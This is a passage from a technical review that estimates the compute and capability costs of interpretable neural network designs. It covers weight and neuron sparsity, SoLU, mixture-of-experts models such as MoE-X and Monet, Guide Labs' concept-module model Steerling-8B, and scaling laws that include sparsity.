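Gao and colleagues' result is still the most relevant one for running a finished model. Their CUDA-core programs were faster than dense multiplication below 1% density. At 0.1% density, they would be about ten times as fast as dense multiplication if running time fell in proportion to density, but the real gain would be smaller because each row has a fixed overhead.

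Venom might offer a similar gain on the tensor cores. At a density of 0.1%, a block of 64 rows by 16 columns contains about one nonzero weight on average. If the weights are randomly placed, only about 0.2% of blocks have nonzero weights in more than four columns, so nearly all the weights would fit the format unchanged. A short separate list, like the one Lu's team uses, could hold the rest. At the speed Madhyastha's team measured, the matrix products would run about six times as fast as dense ones. However, their study tested Venom only on activations, and trained weights may cluster around busy neurons, in which case fewer would fit.

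If the range of 100 to 1,000 times counts every operation the hardware executes, a tenfold gain would still leave a gap of 10 to 100 times for inference.

Training would gain much less, because Gao's models start dense and their weight gradient stays dense. A larger gain would require a model that is very sparse from the start and a way to find good connections without the full gradient. SMET does both at 10% density but doesn't yet save any time.

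Special-purpose chips have yet to prove themselves at this density. The *HighLight* comparison and Cerebras' own claim about training both concern much denser networks.

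## What does sparsity in neurons or experts cost?

Designs that limit the number of active neurons or experts, but leave the weights dense, have far smaller reported penalties than extreme weight sparsity, ranging from nothing measurable to a few times the compute. But they reveal less of the model's computation, and their attention layers are no easier to follow than a dense transformer's.

### Making neurons compete

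Anthropic tried a mild version in 2022. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the nonlinear function in the feed-forward layers with one they called SoLU:

$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \text{softmax}(x)$$

The softmax turns a layer's values into positive shares that add up to 1, with the largest values getting most of the total. Multiplying each value by its share shrinks the smaller values most. The values (4, 1, 4, 1) become roughly (2, 0, 2, 0), and (4, 0, 0, 0) hardly changes. But a feature spread evenly over four neurons, (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size. This pushes training toward giving each feature its own neuron.

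The SoLU activation function alone made neurons easier to interpret, but models using it performed like ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller, and the penalty was greater for larger models. Adding a LayerNorm, a step that rescales a layer's values to a standard size, removed this penalty. SoLU models with 10 million to 50 billion parameters then performed like ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size, and training slowed by less than 1%. Annotators who didn't know which model a neuron came from found a plausible meaning for about 60% of SoLU neurons and 35% of ordinary ones. The difference was smaller in the largest model, at 42% and 33%.

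Part of the recovery probably came from bringing overlapping features back. When SoLU shrinks a feature that is spread over many neurons, the LayerNorm can enlarge it again, so later layers still receive it. The denominator of the softmax cancels out completely:

$$\text{LN}(x \cdot \text{softmax}(x)) = \text{LN}(x \cdot e^{x})$$

Elhage and colleagues found evidence that SoLU hid some features and made them even harder to interpret. They examined activations before the LayerNorm, where these features look like faint background noise. Their annotators spent only a minute or two on each neuron and saw only the texts that activated it most strongly, so they could easily have missed the hidden features. The researchers later added a note to the paper saying they had become more pessimistic about this measure of interpretability.

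SoLU's near-zero performance penalty therefore applies to a model that still contains overlapping features. The version without the LayerNorm better shows how much suppressing them hurts performance, although poorly scaled activations may have caused part of its 30% to 50% penalty.

### Paying for extra neurons

A stricter approach sets all but a few neurons to exactly zero. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained five-layer models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories generated by GPT-4. After the usual ReLU, each feed-forward layer keeps only its $K$ largest activations. A layer has $256M$ neurons, where 256 is the width of the residual stream and $M$ is a multiplier. The team trained 35 models on about 4.9 billion tokens each, combining seven values of $M$ from 1 to 64 with limits of 8, 16, 32 or 64 active neurons, or no limit. The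 final losses roughly follow

$$L = 1.696\,M^{-0.038}K^{-0.015}.$$

Doubling the number of neurons lowers the loss by about 2.6%, whereas doubling the number of active neurons lowers it by only 1%. Going from 64 active neurons to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, but making the layer about 2.3 times as wide offsets this increase. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that very sparse transformers may therefore not have to perform worse.

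The factor of 2.3 understates the disadvantage relative to a dense transformer, because a model with 64 active neurons is usually very sparse already. At $M = 32$, for example, 64 neurons are less than 1% of the layer. A fairer measure is how much wider a sparse model must be to match the loss of a model with no limit on active neurons. The team's main model, with $M = 32$ and $K = 8$, reached a loss of 1.466 nats. The dense model with the same loss has $M = 4$, so the sparse model needed eight times as many neurons.

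| Model | Neurons per layer | Limit on active neurons | Feed-forward multiplications | Interpretability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, $M=1$ | 256 | None | 0.25 | 0.565 |
| Dense, $M=4$ | 1,024 | None | 1 | 0.605 |
| Dense, $M=32$ | 8,192 | None | 8 | 0.667 |
| Sparse, $M=32$ | 8,192 | 8 | 4 | 0.866 |

For each token, the sparse model has to compute all 8,192 activations in a layer to find the eight largest, which takes 8,192 × 256, or about 2.1 million, multiplications. The output step adds only about 2,000 if the software skips every inactive neuron. A dense model with the same loss needs 1,024 × 256 multiplications for each of its two steps, about 0.52 million in total, so the sparse model needs four times as many. If the software multiplies by the zeros instead of skipping them, the sparse model needs eight times as many. Attention takes the same amount of work in both models,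 so including it lowers the ratio for a complete layer to about three, or nearly six without skipping.

Training could compare more favourably. The backward pass makes up two-thirds of a dense layer's training arithmetic but could require almost no arithmetic in the sparse layer. A full training step would then need about 1.3 times as many feed-forward multiplications as in the dense model. The measured gains from TwELL suggest that real software would save less.

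To score interpretability, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of each of 100 neurons from the texts that activated it most, then used the description to guess which of 20 other texts activated the neuron. Random guessing would score 0.5, so the sparse model's score is about 3.5 times as far above chance as the equal-loss dense model's. The wide dense model scored only 0.667, so most of the improvement came from limiting the active neurons. However, the sparse model has more neurons to interpret. It has 40,960 across its five layers, while the equal-loss dense model has 5,120, although at most 40 of the sparse model's neurons are active on any token.

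A further experiment by Korznikov and colleagues supports the idea that the dense model needs fewer neurons because it uses each one for several purposes. They trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate an 8,192-neuron layer from the sparse model. Each dense neuron drew most of its activity from about 150 sparse neurons. One dense neuron combined sparse neurons for body parts, verbs after "they" and expressions of time.

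The sparse model also has small circuits. For 15 of 16 prompts, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to keep the expected next word at 95% or more of its original probability, and the median was 12. But these circuits leave all the attention layers in place, so they explain less than the circuits in OpenAI's weight-sparse models. Some miss alternative routes to the same answer. In a sentence ending in "mirror", three neurons were enough, but removing them left about 90% of the word's probability.

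The eightfold increase in width is a rough estimate. Each of the 35 models was trained once, with the same random seed. Under the fitted formula, a 1% difference in loss corresponds to about a 1.3-fold difference in width, so an unlucky run could change the estimate noticeably. TinyStories is also unusually simple. The sampled neurons respond to features such as loud noises and the moral at the end of a story. Ordinary text contains far more features, and a model that gives each one its own neuron might have to be wider still. Extra width was already becoming less useful, since 23% of neurons were dead at $M = 64$ and $K = 8$, compared with 3.5% at $M = 32$.

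### Why are experts cheaper to skip than neurons?

In a mixture-of-experts layer, the router scores whole blocks of neurons, which takes far less arithmetic than computing every neuron. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, point out that such a layer is mathematically equivalent to one very wide feed-forward layer containing all the experts' neurons, with those of the unused experts set to zero.

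Routing tokens to experts suits a GPU because every expert is an ordinary dense matrix. The software groups the tokens routed to the same expert and multiplies them by that expert's weights in full tiles. It never loads the weights of an expert that receives no tokens. If each token uses one expert in sixteen and the router spreads tokens evenly, a batch of 4,096 tokens gives each expert about 256, which is enough to fill a large tile. By contrast, a layer that picks eight individual neurons for each token breaks up the tiles because neighbouring tokens use different neurons.

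The savings depend on having fairly few, large experts. With thousands of tiny ones, each would receive too few tokens to fill a tile. Unused experts still take up memory, even though they require no arithmetic. Within a large expert, all the neurons run on each token it receives and can share features as they do in a dense model.

Yang and colleagues address that last problem in MoE-X, which has eight experts per layer and uses two on each token. They use ReLU inside the experts so that many neurons have an activation of exactly zero. They also designed a router that favours whichever experts would have the fewest active neurons. Running every expert to count them would defeat the purpose, so the router makes an estimate. It treats an expert's weights as random draws from a bell curve, which means the inputs to its ReLU also follow a bell curve, with a mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$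 that depend on the token. If the expert has $D$ neurons, the expected number active is

$$D\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. If the mean is one standard deviation below zero, about 16% of the neurons will be active, or 325 out of 2,048. The router's scores tracked the true counts closely. They also affect training, because an expert can raise its score by becoming sparser.

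Monet takes the opposite approach and uses an enormous number of small experts. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, gave each layer 262,144 of them. Storing that many separately would take too many parameters, so Monet assembles each expert from two parts. In one version, a layer has 512 input parts $U_i$ and 512 output parts $V_j$, and every pairing is an expert. Leaving out the bias terms, its output is

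$$E_{ij}(x) = V_j\,\sigma(U_i x),$$

where $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function. Two sets of scores rate the input parts and the output parts separately. The model keeps the best of each and multiplies their scores to weight each pair. A second version splits every expert into left and right halves instead, and performs better.

Monet doesn't save compute the way a mixture of experts usually does. Different tokens use different combinations of expert parts, which makes it hard to skip the unused parts efficiently, so the model computes every part on every token and gives the unused ones a weight of zero. Its experts are also not fully separate. Each part belongs to 512 experts, so an expert that responds to the names of U.S. states shares parameters with 1,022 others.

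### How do these designs compare with dense models?

Yang and colleagues ran their most careful comparison on records of chess games, where a researcher can check a neuron's activity against the position on the board. They gave the dense model and MoE-X the same number of active parameters. The dense model has 4,096 neurons per layer, while MoE-X uses two of its eight experts, each with 2,048 neurons, so MoE-X has four times as many feed-forward weights in total.

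Both interpretability measures run from 0 to 1. Coverage measures how well the best single neuron detects each of 768 facts about the board, such as whether a white knight is on a particular square, averaged over all the facts. Reconstruction measures how much of the position can be recovered from neurons that are right at least 95% of the time when they signal a given fact. The ordinary mixture-of-experts model in the table is a Switch Transformer, a standard design from Google.

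| Model | Loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense with SoLU | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Monet, better-scoring version | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Ordinary mixture | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

MoE-X appears to improve interpretability without increasing loss, but Yang and colleagues built it from a dense model they had already trained, and then trained it further. When they gave the dense model the same extra training, its coverage rose to 0.377 and its reconstruction to 0.674. An MoE-X trained from scratch did better on coverage (0.398) and slightly worse on reconstruction (0.657). The dense model in the main table has the same interpretability scores as the one without extra training, so MoE-X's lower loss may come from longer training.

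The new router also contributes little, since ReLU experts with a standard router already had a reconstruction score of 0.829. The design's main advantage in this test seems to come from combining ReLU with a trained starting point, and a developer could adopt both without changing the router.

MoE-X small reached a perplexity of 19.4 on web pages, compared with 22.8 for GPT-2 small. But it used 180 million active parameters to GPT-2's 124 million, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the design. An ordinary mixture-of-experts model with the same number of active parameters is a better baseline. It did better than MoE-X at the small size, with a perplexity of 18.4, and worse at the medium size, with 15.4 to MoE-X's 14.8. Under the power-law conversion with Guide Labs' exponent, these gaps are equivalent to MoE-X needing about 1.4 times as much compute at the small size and about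 a quarter less at the medium size. Because there is only one result at each size and the two differ in direction, any performance loss from making the mixture more interpretable is too small to measure here.

Park and colleagues compared Monet with dense models that use the Llama design. They trained both on 100 billion tokens with roughly the same total number of parameters, though Monet had 8% to 10% more. Compute should also be similar, because Monet computes all its parts on every token. The table gives the average accuracy of Monet's better version over eight benchmarks, with no worked examples in the prompt and then with five.

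| Parameters, dense and Monet | Dense, no examples | Monet, no examples | Dense, five examples | Monet, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 770 million, 850 million | 46.3% | 45.3% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| 1.3 billion, 1.4 billion | 48.4% | 47.8% | 51.8% | 51.0% |
| 3.8 billion, 4.1 billion | 52.0% | 51.1% | 56.7% | 55.0% |

Monet scores 0.6 to 1.7 points lower in every column. The gap appears at all three model sizes, which is good evidence that Monet's design slightly reduces capability. Converting the gap into a compute multiplier would require the models' loss values.

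In return, Monet's experts can be removed selectively. Park and colleagues counted an expert as specialised in a subject or programming language if the router chose it at least twice as often for that one as for any other. Removing the Python experts from a model trained on code lowered its success rate on Python problems by 30.6 percentage points, and on problems in five other languages by an average of about 1.1 points. One expert responds to "Bay" in place names such as the Bay Area, while another responds to the same letters in "Bayesian".

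The chess results seem to contradict this, because Monet scored below the dense model on both interpretability measures. Yang and colleagues, who were promoting a rival design, attribute the low scores to Monet's shared parts, which they say prevent experts from working independently. But the two tests measure different things, since an expert can be useful mainly for Python and still contain neurons that respond to several unrelated details of Python code. Monet may therefore be better suited to removing a skill from a model than to explaining how the model carries it out.

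### How interpretable are ordinary mixtures?

Large developers already use mixtures of experts for their efficiency. If these models are also easier to interpret than dense ones, developers get that benefit without giving up anything extra. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) tested whether they are easier to interpret on 12 published models, comparing mixtures with dense models that have similar numbers of active parameters.

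They chose 58 concepts, including parts of speech, LaTeX commands and features of computer code. For each concept, they trained a simple classifier to detect it from only $k$ neurons, with $k$ between 1 and 64. If one neuron works nearly as well as 64, that neuron probably represents the concept by itself. If performance keeps rising as the classifier gets more neurons, the concept is probably spread among them.

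In the mixture-of-experts models, a single neuron was often enough, while the dense models needed many more. The gap was larger for mixtures that used a smaller share of their experts. Mixtral-8x7B, which uses a quarter of them, did worse than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6%. Total size doesn't seem to explain the gap. OLMoE has 7 billion parameters and uses about a billion on each token, yet it did better than OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family.

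The method probably exaggerates the advantage. Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, so routing had already partly sorted the tokens. They also reported the best expert in the best layer, which gives a mixture many more chances to score well by luck. They began with 5,000 tokens per concept. An average expert in a model that uses 6% of its experts would receive about 300 of them, leaving around 75 for the final test. Routing could also unbalance the sample. If 90% of the tokens an expert received contained the concept, a classifier that labeled every token as positive would get an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of about 0.95.

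The chess experiment provides partly independent support, because it didn't restrict the test to tokens that the router had sent to a particular expert. The ordinary mixture beat even the dense model with extra training, by 0.05 on coverage and 0.06 on reconstruction. But the mixture had four times as many neurons among which to find the best match for each fact, so some of this smaller gap may also be due to chance. Together, the two studies make a moderate improvement likely. They don't show that neurons in ordinary mixtures usually have a single meaning, and Herbst and colleagues say that some overlap probably remains.

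Whole experts may be easier to describe than their neurons. Herbst and colleagues showed a language model 20 passages in which an expert contributed especially strongly and asked it to describe the expert in one sentence. They then tested whether the description could distinguish passages that used the expert from passages that used others. Most descriptions had F1 scores above 0.8. One expert in OLMoE helps close brackets in LaTeX, another completes the names of chemicals, and a third works mainly on patents and legal documents.

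The team then wrote new sentences for 30 of the experts, each meant to make one expert promote a particular word. In most cases, the expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to that word. On sentences written for other experts, the router left that expert out 80% of the time. This is good evidence that the descriptions predict when an expert will be used, but it doesn't show how the expert works internally or what the model would do without it.

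Other researchers are more sceptical of ordinary mixture-of-experts models. Korznikov and colleagues, citing Guo and colleagues (2026), say that the active units in these models still respond to several unrelated things. Park and colleagues found no experts in OLMoE that met their definition of a subject specialist. When they removed the experts most active in a given subject, performance often fell in other subjects too.

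These findings are compatible if experts specialise in narrow operations that many subjects share. An expert that closes LaTeX brackets would be active in physics, mathematics and economics papers, so it would fail Park's test but still have a clear description. A developer could use such descriptions to identify which experts a model used to write a formula. Removing all of the model's physics knowledge would be much harder, because that knowledge would be divided among experts that are also used for other subjects.

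## What does a layer of named concepts cost?

The startup Guide Labs chooses and names its concepts before training a model to use them, whereas researchers who describe the experts in a published model have to work out what each one does after training. Its researchers, Madsen and colleagues, conclude that this approach shifts the capability scaling curve by a small, fixed amount, so the penalty does not grow with scale. If they are right, a concept module needs far less extra compute than weight sparsity does.

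The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion because its business is building such models. Classmethod's *Can You See What's Inside?* reports that the company raised $9 million in seed funding. Its chief executive, Adebayo, supervised the study and presents such models as a new paradigm in *Interpretable Intelligence* (2024).

### How the module works

The last layer of a transformer produces a vector $h$ for each position, and a final matrix turns that vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The concept module sits between the two. It computes an activation between 0 and 1 for each concept, multiplies it by a vector that belongs to that concept, and adds up the results:

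$$\bar h = \underbrace{\sum_i k_i K_i}_{\text{named concepts}} + \underbrace{\sum_j u_j U_j}_{\text{learned concepts}} + \varepsilon$$

Here $k_i$ and $u_j$ are the activations, $K_i$ and $U_j$ are the concept vectors, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder, the part of $h$ that the two sums leave out. Steerling-8B, the company's largest model, has 33,732 named concepts and 101,196 learned ones, which have no labels during training. Because the final matrix is linear, each token's score splits exactly into one contribution per concept and one from the remainder. For example, a score of 8 for "goal" might consist of 3 from a concept for football, 4 from other concepts and 1 from the remainder.

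The three parts always add up to exactly $h$, however good or bad the concepts are, because the module defines the remainder as whatever the other two parts leave out. If the module wrongly detects football in a recipe, it adds the football vector and the remainder cancels it. The prediction stays the same, but the explanation lists football as a contributor. The quality of the explanation therefore depends on how well training makes the activations accurate and keeps the remainder small.

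It also follows that anyone running the finished model could skip the module and get the same text. They would need it only to explain an output or to steer the model by strengthening or suppressing a concept. Any loss of capability has to come from the module's effect on training, which minimises the sum of four losses:

- The language-modelling loss is the usual prediction error, computed from $\bar h$.
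- The concept loss compares the named concepts with labels. The labels cover whole passages, so the module's estimate that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage is $1 - \prod_t (1 - k_t)$, where $k_t$ is its activation on token $t$. Activations of 0.5 on two tokens and 0 elsewhere give 0.75.
- The reconstruction loss trains the learned concepts to match what is left of $h$ after subtracting the correct named concepts.
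- The independence loss penalises correlation between the named part and the learned part, so that they don't carry the same information.

Madsen and colleagues use the last two losses to train only the network that computes the learned concepts. Only the first two losses train the backbone, the transformer below the module. The backbone might lose capability by using some of its capacity to recognise concepts. Training also randomly drops parts of the remainder, at a rate of 10% to 30%, to reduce the model's reliance on it.

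### Parameters, compute and labels

The list of concepts is the same length in every model, so the module grows only in proportion to the width $d$ of the residual stream, whereas the backbone grows roughly with $d^2$ times the number of layers. Madsen and colleagues count the training FLOPs per token as

$$\underbrace{6P + 12LdN}_{\text{backbone}} + \underbrace{12dn}_{\text{named}} + \underbrace{6(2dR + Rm)}_{\text{learned}},$$

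where $P$ is the number of backbone weights, $L$ the number of layers and $N$ the sequence length of 4,096. The numbers of named and learned concepts are $n$ and $m$. To save space, the learned concepts' vectors are combinations of only $R = 256$ directions. Applying the formula to the published model sizes gives the last column of the table.

| Backbone parameters | Module's share of all parameters | Extra training compute per token |
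|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 89% | 191% |
| 85 million | 55% | 52% |
| 400 million | 26% | 19% |
| 1.5 billion | 12% | 10% |
| 8 billion | 4% | about 3% |

The formula leaves out the compute used to label the training text. To build the list of concepts, the company had a 24-billion-parameter language model write about 500 million tags for 44 million short passages, then clustered and merged the tags. A 0.6-billion-parameter model labelled the whole corpus, using roughly 1.2 billion FLOPs per token, about 2% of the compute needed to train Steerling-8B on the same token. Writing the original tags probably added another percent or two. For the 10-million-parameter model, labelling a token takes more compute than training on it, though a developer can reuse one set of labels for many models.

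### What did the sweep compare?

Guide Labs' IsoFLOP sweep compares autoregressive and diffusion models, each with and without the module. The diffusion model learns to fill in masked tokens and writes text in blocks of 64 tokens, in any order within a block. Guide Labs prefers diffusion because training with masks prepares the model for missing words, so researchers can measure how much a word in the prompt mattered by comparing it with a mask.

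All four families use the same web text, optimiser and peak learning rate. The table gives the fitted exponents and irreducible losses, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Family | Compute budgets (FLOPs) | Loss exponent | Irreducible loss, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | $6 \times 10^{18}$ to $10^{20}$ | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Autoregressive with module | $10^{19}$ to $3.1 \times 10^{20}$ | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
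| Diffusion | $6 \times 10^{18}$ to $10^{20}$ | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with module | $10^{19}$ to $3.1 \times 10^{20}$ | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

The sweep's listed compute budgets span a factor of 17 without the module and 31 with it, although Madsen and colleagues say the sweep covers three orders of magnitude. Even between the smallest plain model and the largest one with a module, the factor is only about 50. Adding Steerling-8B extends the range well past a thousandfold, but only for diffusion models with the module.

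The researchers trained model families with and without the module at two of the same compute budgets, $10^{19}$ and $3 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs, where the difference in loss would directly measure the module's effect. They plot these losses but don't state the difference, so their claim depends on the fitted curves.

### Is the offset small and fixed?

The module shifts the loss exponent, so its penalty changes with compute. If the autoregressive exponents hold, the loss with the module divided by the loss without it is proportional to $C^{-0.010}$, where $C$ is compute. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, that ratio falls by about 7%, equivalent to a threefold change in the compute multiplier. For diffusion models, it would fall by about 12%.

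Taken literally, this is better than a fixed penalty. If the module raised an autoregressive model's loss by 3% at $10^{19}$ FLOPs, the gap would close at about 19 times that budget. Larger models would then predict text better with the module than without it, though there is no obvious reason why they should.

Madsen and colleagues don't claim that it will. They attribute the steeper slope to the smallest models being handicapped, because the concept list takes up most of their parameters. The extra compute would steepen the slope, but probably not enough to account for the whole change. By the usual rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter, the best models at the lowest and highest compute budgets would have roughly 200 million and 1.5 billion parameters. The module adds about 31% to the compute of the smaller model and 10% to that of the larger. This would steepen the autoregressive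 exponent by about 0.003, but the fitted shift is 0.010. Recognising thousands of concepts might also take up a larger share of a small model's capacity, or the fit might be imprecise, since each exponent comes from only four points.

The irreducible losses suggest that the fits' imprecision is a serious problem. Adding a module can't make web text inherently more predictable, yet the fitted floor falls by 0.66 nats for autoregressive models and 0.72 for diffusion models. The diffusion fits imply that Steerling-8B, with a predicted loss of 2.61 nats, should outperform any model of the same kind without a module, because the floor for those models is 2.66 even with unlimited compute. The intervals are wide enough to include more plausible values, but such fits can't show how large the penalty is at 8 billion parameters.

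Diffusion models also have no exact loss per token, so researchers must estimate it. For the same plain diffusion models, four estimation methods gave exponents between −0.039 and −0.071 and floors between 1.9 and 3.4. The researchers used one method for both diffusion families, which makes the comparison fair, but a different method could give a different shift.

In the sweep, the module caused no visible collapse in scaling at these budgets, and the fits show no sign of a penalty that grows with compute. These results don't establish that the penalty is small and fixed.

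### How capable is Steerling-8B?

Steerling-8B trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. Its loss was 2.72 nats, 0.11 above the prediction from the small models. That is a good result for an extrapolation to almost 250 times their largest budget. But those models also had the module, so the result shows that loss is fairly predictable with the module in place. It doesn't show that the module needs little extra compute. The error of 0.11 nats is also too large to detect a compute penalty of 1.3 times, which would add only about 0.05 nats at this level of loss.

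Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), published when the model was released in February, reported performance within range of models trained on two to seven times as much data. The later study's range of 2 to 16 times refers to compute. The table gives average scores on seven tests for the base models and on six partly different tests for versions trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
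|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6% | 33.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2% | 27.9% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3% | 37.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0% | 55.4% |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4% | Not listed |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8% | 54.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% | 51.7% |

The base version of Steerling-8B scores about 11% below the average of the other six models, close to the company's figure of 10%. It beats two older models in that group and trails the other four by 8 to 16 points. The instruction-tuned version scores about 26% below its competitors' average.

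LLaDA is the closest match to Steerling-8B, because it is also a masked diffusion model but has no concept module. The two base models score almost the same on HellaSwag, with 70.3% for Steerling-8B and 70.5% for LLaDA. LLaDA scores higher on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge (65.9% to 46.4%), and on grade-school mathematics (70.3% to 44.4%). But LLaDA was also trained on different data with at least twice the compute, so the concept module may have little to do with the difference.

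Some of Steerling-8B's weaknesses clearly have causes other than the concept module. As its training schedule masked more of the text, up to about 80% of the tokens, its MMLU score fell roughly a quarter from its peak. The corpus also contained little mathematics or code. Training on a final 150 billion tokens, with lighter masking and a better data mixture, raised the MMLU score from 29.8% to 46.4% and the mathematics score from 14.0% to 44.4%. Changes this large could easily hide the module's effect.

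Isolating that effect would require a second 8-billion-parameter diffusion model with the same data and schedule but no module. Guide Labs didn't train one, so the cost at 8 billion parameters is unmeasured. The omission is understandable, since the main pretraining run used 320 A100 GPUs for about three weeks. The company's tests of individual design choices, on models with about 1.5 billion parameters, all include the module too. Guide Labs released the finished model but not the training code, which makes it harder for outsiders to train the comparison model themselves.

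A comparison between diffusion models would not show whether giving up autoregressive training reduces capability. The company made that change partly to obtain better explanations, so a developer who wants the whole design would need to know this too.

### What happens without the remainder?

The remainder lets the backbone influence predictions without going through the concepts, and Guide Labs kept it because removing it harmed the model. The company's *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* therefore overstates the module's role when it describes it as a bottleneck that forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts.

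In a test on a 1.5-billion-parameter backbone, the version without a remainder had a higher loss throughout training. Its HellaSwag accuracy levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% for the version with a remainder. Random guessing scores 25%, so removing the remainder eliminated almost half of the model's advantage over chance. Madsen and colleagues call the capability penalty large and persistent, and are unsure how it would change in bigger models.

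The concept module appears to take away little capability when the model can bypass its concepts, but the loss is obvious even at a small scale when every prediction has to pass through them. Part of that loss might come from a design shortcut that lets the learned concepts add information in only 256 directions, while the test model's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions. The remainder may therefore carry information that a less compressed module could hold. Giving each learned concept an unrestricted vector raised the module's share of the token scores from about 80% to 90%, but the published tests don't include an unrestricted module without a remainder.

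In the finished base model, the remainder accounts for about 12% of the total size of the contributions to a token's score. The other 88% combines named and learned concepts, so it doesn't show how much of a prediction comes from named concepts alone.

### How much do the concepts explain?

The module decomposes only the last step of the computation and leaves the 32 transformer layers of Steerling-8B opaque. Madsen and colleagues say that they don't claim the entire model is understandable. If the model names the wrong city, for example, a user might learn that a concept for French geography contributed to the answer, but not how the layers retrieved the wrong fact.

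The names are approximate even at the last step. A language model rated labels for new text on a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 means a weak connection to the passage, and the average was 2.94. In a human study, people rated how well different names fitted words typical of a concept. The company's names averaged 3.98 and names written by other participants averaged 3.50, so the names themselves seem reasonable, though this comparison covered only 34 concepts.

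The forum user simulus, in *simulus shortform*, worried that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable without those concepts affecting its decisions, as in the example of football in a recipe. Steering is some evidence against the strongest version of this worry, because adding a concept's vector to the model's layers changes what it writes. In a test on 72 random concepts, a language model scored how clearly each concept appeared in the text, from 0 to 2. The average was 0.03 without steering, 0.91 when the prompt named the concept and 1.07 with steering. However, text quality was lower with steering (0.97) than with prompting (1.59), and roughly a third of the less common concepts never became active. Extra training on steering later improved both scores and left benchmark results almost unchanged.

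These results show that adding the concept vectors can influence the output, but not that the model normally relies on those concepts to reach its answers.

Madsen and colleagues also claim that models become more interpretable as they grow. In their small models, larger compute budgets brought more accurate concept detection, less overlap between named and learned concepts, a smaller remainder and concept vectors that matched their names better. The results for Steerling-8B are less consistent. The base model's overlap score was 1.55 (lower is better). The researchers count this as better than expected because a fit based on compute alone had predicted 2.16. But a second fit, based on model size and training tokens, had predicted 0.62, and it explained more of the variation among the small models. Instruction tuning then raised the score to 2.86. The claim also covers only the module's output,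 since none of these measures tests whether the backbone becomes easier to understand.

### Other models built around concepts

Earlier concept-bottleneck models faced the same trade-off. Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020 for classifiers, which predicted a set of named concepts and then used only those concepts to choose an answer. Later researchers relaxed this restriction to recover accuracy, according to Madsen and colleagues. Ismail and colleagues added unlabelled concepts when they adapted the design to generative models in 2024. Both changes let a model carry information that the named concepts can't express, much as Steerling's learned concepts and remainder do.

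Some language models use other interpretable units. Backpack models (Hewitt and colleagues, 2023) give each token several "sense vectors" that represent different aspects of its meaning. PRISM (Ley and colleagues, 2026) builds each prediction from a few learned prototypes, each tied to a group of similar training examples, so a user can trace an output to related training text without a list of concept names. Madsen and colleagues say that all these models are much smaller than Steerling-8B and use far fewer concepts. They could help show which kind of bottleneck reduces capability least, but they can't replace the missing comparison at 8 billion parameters.

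## Does the gap narrow or widen with scale?

Nearly all the evidence on decomposable architectures comes from small models, so estimating how far a large one would fall behind a dense transformer requires knowing how the gap changes with scale. "The gap" can mean either the difference in loss at equal compute or the compute multiplier needed to reach equal loss, and one can shrink while the other stays the same.

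On a graph of loss, an interpretable design can appear to be catching up with a dense model even if it always needs ten times as much compute to match it. Suppose the dense model's reducible loss falls as $C^{-0.15}$, where $C$ is compute. At equal compute, the interpretable design then has $10^{0.15} = 1.41$ times the dense model's reducible loss. When the dense model's reducible loss is 1.0 nats, the gap is 0.41 nats. With about 100 times more compute, the dense model's reducible loss falls to 0.5 nats and the gap narrows to 0.21 nats. For the gap to stay at 0.41 nats, the compute multiplier would have to grow from 10 to about 55.

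A shrinking gap in nats therefore does not show that a design is becoming more compute-efficient relative to dense models. To determine that, researchers need to know how the compute multiplier changes with scale.

### Scaling laws that include sparsity

Frantar, Riquelme and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models*, added weight sparsity to the usual scaling law:

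$$L = \left(a_S(1-S)^{b_S} + c_S\right)N^{-b_N} + \left(\frac{a_D}{D}\right)^{b_D} + c$$

Here $S$ is the share of weights that are zero, $N$ is the number of nonzero weights in the finished model, $D$ is the amount of training data, and $c$ is the irreducible loss. The constants $a_S$, $b_S$ and $c_S$ describe the effect of sparsity, $b_N$ the effect of size, and $a_D$ and $b_D$ the effect of data. The team fitted the law to 48 language models with 1.3 million to 85 million nonzero weights, and separately to 112 image models. Sparsity was 0%, 50%, 75% or 87.5%, and the training data didn't repeat.

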